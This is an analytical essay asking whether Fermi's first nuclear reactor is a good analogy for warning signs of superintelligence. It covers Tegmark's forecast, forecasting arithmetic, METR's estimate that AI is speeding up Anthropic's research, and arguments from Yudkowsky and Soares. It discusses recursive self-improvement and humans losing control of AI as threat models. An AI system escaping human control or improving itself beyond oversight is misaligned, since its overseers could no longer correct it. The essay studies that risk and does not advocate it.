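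## Whether the reactor tells us anything about AI

Tegmark is right that a harmless event can be good evidence that a danger will soon follow. The Chicago reactor hurt nobody, and people who waited for injuries before taking atomic weapons seriously would not have done so until the bombing of Hiroshima.

Tegmark made the case for acting early in *Superintelligence*, a debate with Dean Ball published by Cognitive Revolution. Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said the United States usually regulates a technology gradually, as people build it, learn from using it, sue over the harms and turn the lessons into standards. He expected this to take a decade or more for AI. Tegmark agreed that learning from mistakes had worked for fire and cars, but said it becomes a bad strategy once a technology is so powerful that a single mistake is too many, as with hydrogen bombs.

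Ball opposes a ban on superintelligence, but he has acted on a warning sign himself. In 2024 he opposed a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, partly because he doubted that the next models would help anyone make a biological weapon. He said he would reconsider if a model showed deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI released such a model, o1, around the time the bill failed, and Ball later supported a narrower bill. He had named the sign in advance and could explain how it might lead to the danger: a model that reasons about biology can use specialised biology software, and somebody can then make the resulting virus in a laboratory. Tegmark's path to uncontrollable AI starts with AI that writes code and doesn't require it to pass for a human.

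### Theory, thresholds and intentions

Fermi could calculate what a bigger pile would do, and Bush could list most of the work needed to get from the reactor to a bomb, but nobody can write such a list for superintelligence. Researchers have no measurement like k that shows how far a language model is from being uncontrollable.

The best reply to this comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. The book's online supplement includes an essay on Fermi's reactor, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, in which two imaginary people argue about a pile of warm bricks that nobody understands. One sees no reason to stop adding bricks while scientists still disagree about where the danger starts. The other answers that the disagreement should make them more worried, because it means they don't know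 what they are doing.

That is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't support Tegmark's "few years", because people who don't know where the threshold is could be close to it or far from it.

The reactor also had a sharp threshold, at k = 1. Nothing comparable happens inside a language model when judges start taking it for the human more than half the time. GPT-4.5 exceeded 50% in San Diego only because of its instructions.

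Tegmark could answer that a warning can be useful without marking an exact threshold. A falling barometer is useful even though no single reading marks the start of a storm. But people trust barometers because they have compared many readings with many storms, and they can't make that comparison for superintelligence because nobody has yet seen it arrive.

Another difference is that governments built the bomb on purpose, while Tegmark fears a loss of control that hardly anyone wants. This affects the timing, because the gap between reactor and bomb depended heavily on political decisions, as in France and Canada.

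Tegmark has a strong reply here, because an outcome can be disastrous without anyone wanting it. In his TIME essay, he points out that people drove the West African black rhino extinct not because they hated rhinos, but because they were smarter and had other uses for its habitat and horns. Companies are also trying to build superintelligence, and if nobody knows how to control it, their deliberate work could itself cause an accident.

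This reply makes the danger more plausible, but it no longer relies on the comparison with the reactor. What companies are trying to build, and how little anyone knows about controlling it, would be just as worrying if the reactor had never been built.

### How far a warning sign should move a forecast

The strength of a warning sign depends on how much more likely it is to appear when the danger is near than when it is far away. The following numbers illustrate this and are not estimates about AI.

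Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that superintelligence will arrive within five years. Out of 100 equally likely futures, it arrives by then in ten. The forecaster then sees a sign that is three times as likely if superintelligence is near, appearing in six of those ten futures (60%) and 18 of the other 90 (20%). Superintelligence is near in six of the 24 futures with the sign, so the forecast should rise to 25%.

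If the sign were 60% likely to appear whether or not superintelligence was near, it would appear in six of the ten futures where superintelligence is near and 54 of the 90 where it isn't. Six out of 60 is still 10%, so seeing the sign wouldn't change the forecast. To raise the forecast to 50%, the sign would have to be nine times as likely to appear when superintelligence is near as when it isn't.

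Even an impressive success in the Turing test is weak evidence that superintelligence is near if machines would also pass fairly often in futures where it is still a long way off. They probably would, since five minutes of small talk demands little.

How much an event should change a forecast also depends on how expected it was. Tegmark's colleagues who had thought that anything like ChatGPT was decades away had good reason to shorten their forecasts when it appeared, well before any model passed the three-party test. Similarly, Fermi's measurements had made success very likely by the morning of 2 December 1942, so the successful run should not have changed a well-informed forecast much, though a failure would have changed it more.

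### The "few years" so far

The United States tested its first nuclear bomb two years and seven months after the first reactor ran. The same interval, counted from Tegmark's Guardian interview in May 2024, ends in December 2026. People have not lost control of AI in the sense he meant, but he said only that they "might have a few years", which could easily be longer than two years and seven months.

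The starting point is also uncertain. If GPT-4 passed the test when it came out in March 2023, as Bengio suggested, the American interval ended in October 2025. If GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass, the interval ends in September 2027. The two dates are almost two years apart, a large error in a forecast of "a few years".

Tegmark also predicted in spring 2024 that AI would take over more and more of the work of developing AI, and that prediction is easier to check against events.

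### AI research as a chain reaction

Unlike a chain reaction, conversation doesn't sustain itself, because fooling one judge doesn't make a machine better at fooling the next. A machine that helps design a better successor is a closer parallel.

In the TIME essay, Tegmark quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's early version of the argument for recursive self-improvement, the result of which Good called an "intelligence explosion". The essay also lists things that people once thought developers of powerful AI should avoid, starting with teaching it to code, because that makes recursive self-improvement easier. On Tegmark's own account, then, programming ability should be a better warning sign than conversation.

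The most direct evidence of such a process comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

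The estimate is rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

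METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. This fits the idea of a warning sign much better than a chatbot passing for a person does, because the models were not very dangerous themselves but there was a known way for them to bring more dangerous ones closer.

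Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings Cotra's very uncertain estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

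Whether research like this becomes a chain reaction depends on two opposing effects. Better AI speeds up the search for new ideas, while the shortage of easy ones slows it down. Suppose, again as an illustration, that AI takes 12 months to double in capability and that each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. The doublings then take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, and an endless series of them would fit into five years. If each doubling instead takes 110% as long as the last, progress slows even though AI is still helping. The dividing line at 100% is the closest counterpart to k = 1.

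We can't tell from METR's estimate which side of that line AI research is on. A pile below k = 1 also multiplies stray neutrons, but its reaction dies out without new ones. AI that makes researchers ten times as fast could similarly multiply human work without being able to continue the research alone.

The better comparison may therefore be with the nightly indium-foil measurements, which Fermi's team used to tell how close the unfinished pile was to sustaining a reaction. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. As a result, outsiders can't check the most important part of the case.

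AI may have no equivalent of 2 December, even if the process becomes self-sustaining. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, but thinks that at some point it will clearly have begun.

### What forecasters made of the evidence

Five days after METR published its estimate, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

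They reached these forecasts partly by extending several trends, which lead to different dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's existing model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

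These methods are not independent, because they all rely on data from Anthropic. The forecasts have also changed a lot. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large a chance of under 4%.

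A forecast can still be right after a big revision. Bush's date for the bomb slipped by more than a year between June and December 1942, and his later forecast was good. But Bush was mostly estimating how long it would take to build and run factories, while the AI Futures Project is also estimating how hard the remaining scientific problems are. Mowshowitz, who takes the prospect of superintelligence in 2027 seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%.

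Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers describe these as first results and plan to repeat the tests with better models.

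METR's estimate and these rejected papers can both be right, because METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. The disagreement is about how much of AI research consists of such tasks. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, but not whether a research question deserves a year of work. If AI has to get good at tasks that are hard to check before research can run without people, the trends in the table could slow well before their projected dates.

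Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Even if AI finds a new drug quickly, for example, the clinical trials still take years. The Manhattan Project faced a similar delay after the reactor ran and shortened it by spending enormous sums on factories. The argument is weaker against Tegmark's particular fear, because a company could lose control of a system in its own data centres before hospitals or other firms had adopted it.

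These objections are to a wider outlook that Tegmark shares, and none addresses the reactor comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), from the Knight First Amendment Institute, doesn't address it either, but objects to treating AI as something like a separate species. Tegmark spoke of superintelligence in those terms in his debate with Ball. Ball's criticism was that "superintelligence" is too vague to ban by law and that rules written before anyone has experience tend to be unrealistic.

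### The lesson Yudkowsky and Soares draw

Tegmark treats the reactor as a sign of how soon the danger from superintelligence would come. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are as worried about superintelligence as he is, ask instead why an experiment with so few visible precautions, in the middle of a large city, did not end in disaster.

Compton had avoided asking the university's president for permission, since the president would have had to refuse. The pile had no containment building. Yudkowsky and Soares think it was safe because Fermi understood the process in advance and knew where to stop. He took k to 1.0006. He knew before he started that at about 1.0065, the neutrons released at the instant of fission would sustain the reaction without the delayed ones, and it would grow too fast for anyone to control by hand.

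They don't claim that his understanding made the experiment perfectly safe. An unknown effect could have appeared as the reaction grew, as one did in Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test. Its designers assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react, but it did, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they expected. A similar surprise in Chicago could have made part of the city uninhabitable, but it could not have killed everyone on Earth.

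Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI developers are running a more dangerous experiment with far less understanding. The lack of a theory weakens Tegmark's forecast but is the main support for their argument. That argument doesn't depend on the Turing test meaning anything or on superintelligence being only a few years away.

Their argument leaves out that Fermi learned much of what he knew about the pile by building about thirty smaller ones. This gives some support to Ball's view that researchers can only find out whether superintelligence is safe by building at least parts of it under tight constraints. But Fermi's team knew that a pile below k = 1 could not run away, so they could learn from the small ones without risking a disaster. AI developers have no comparable way to tell which systems are small enough to study safely.
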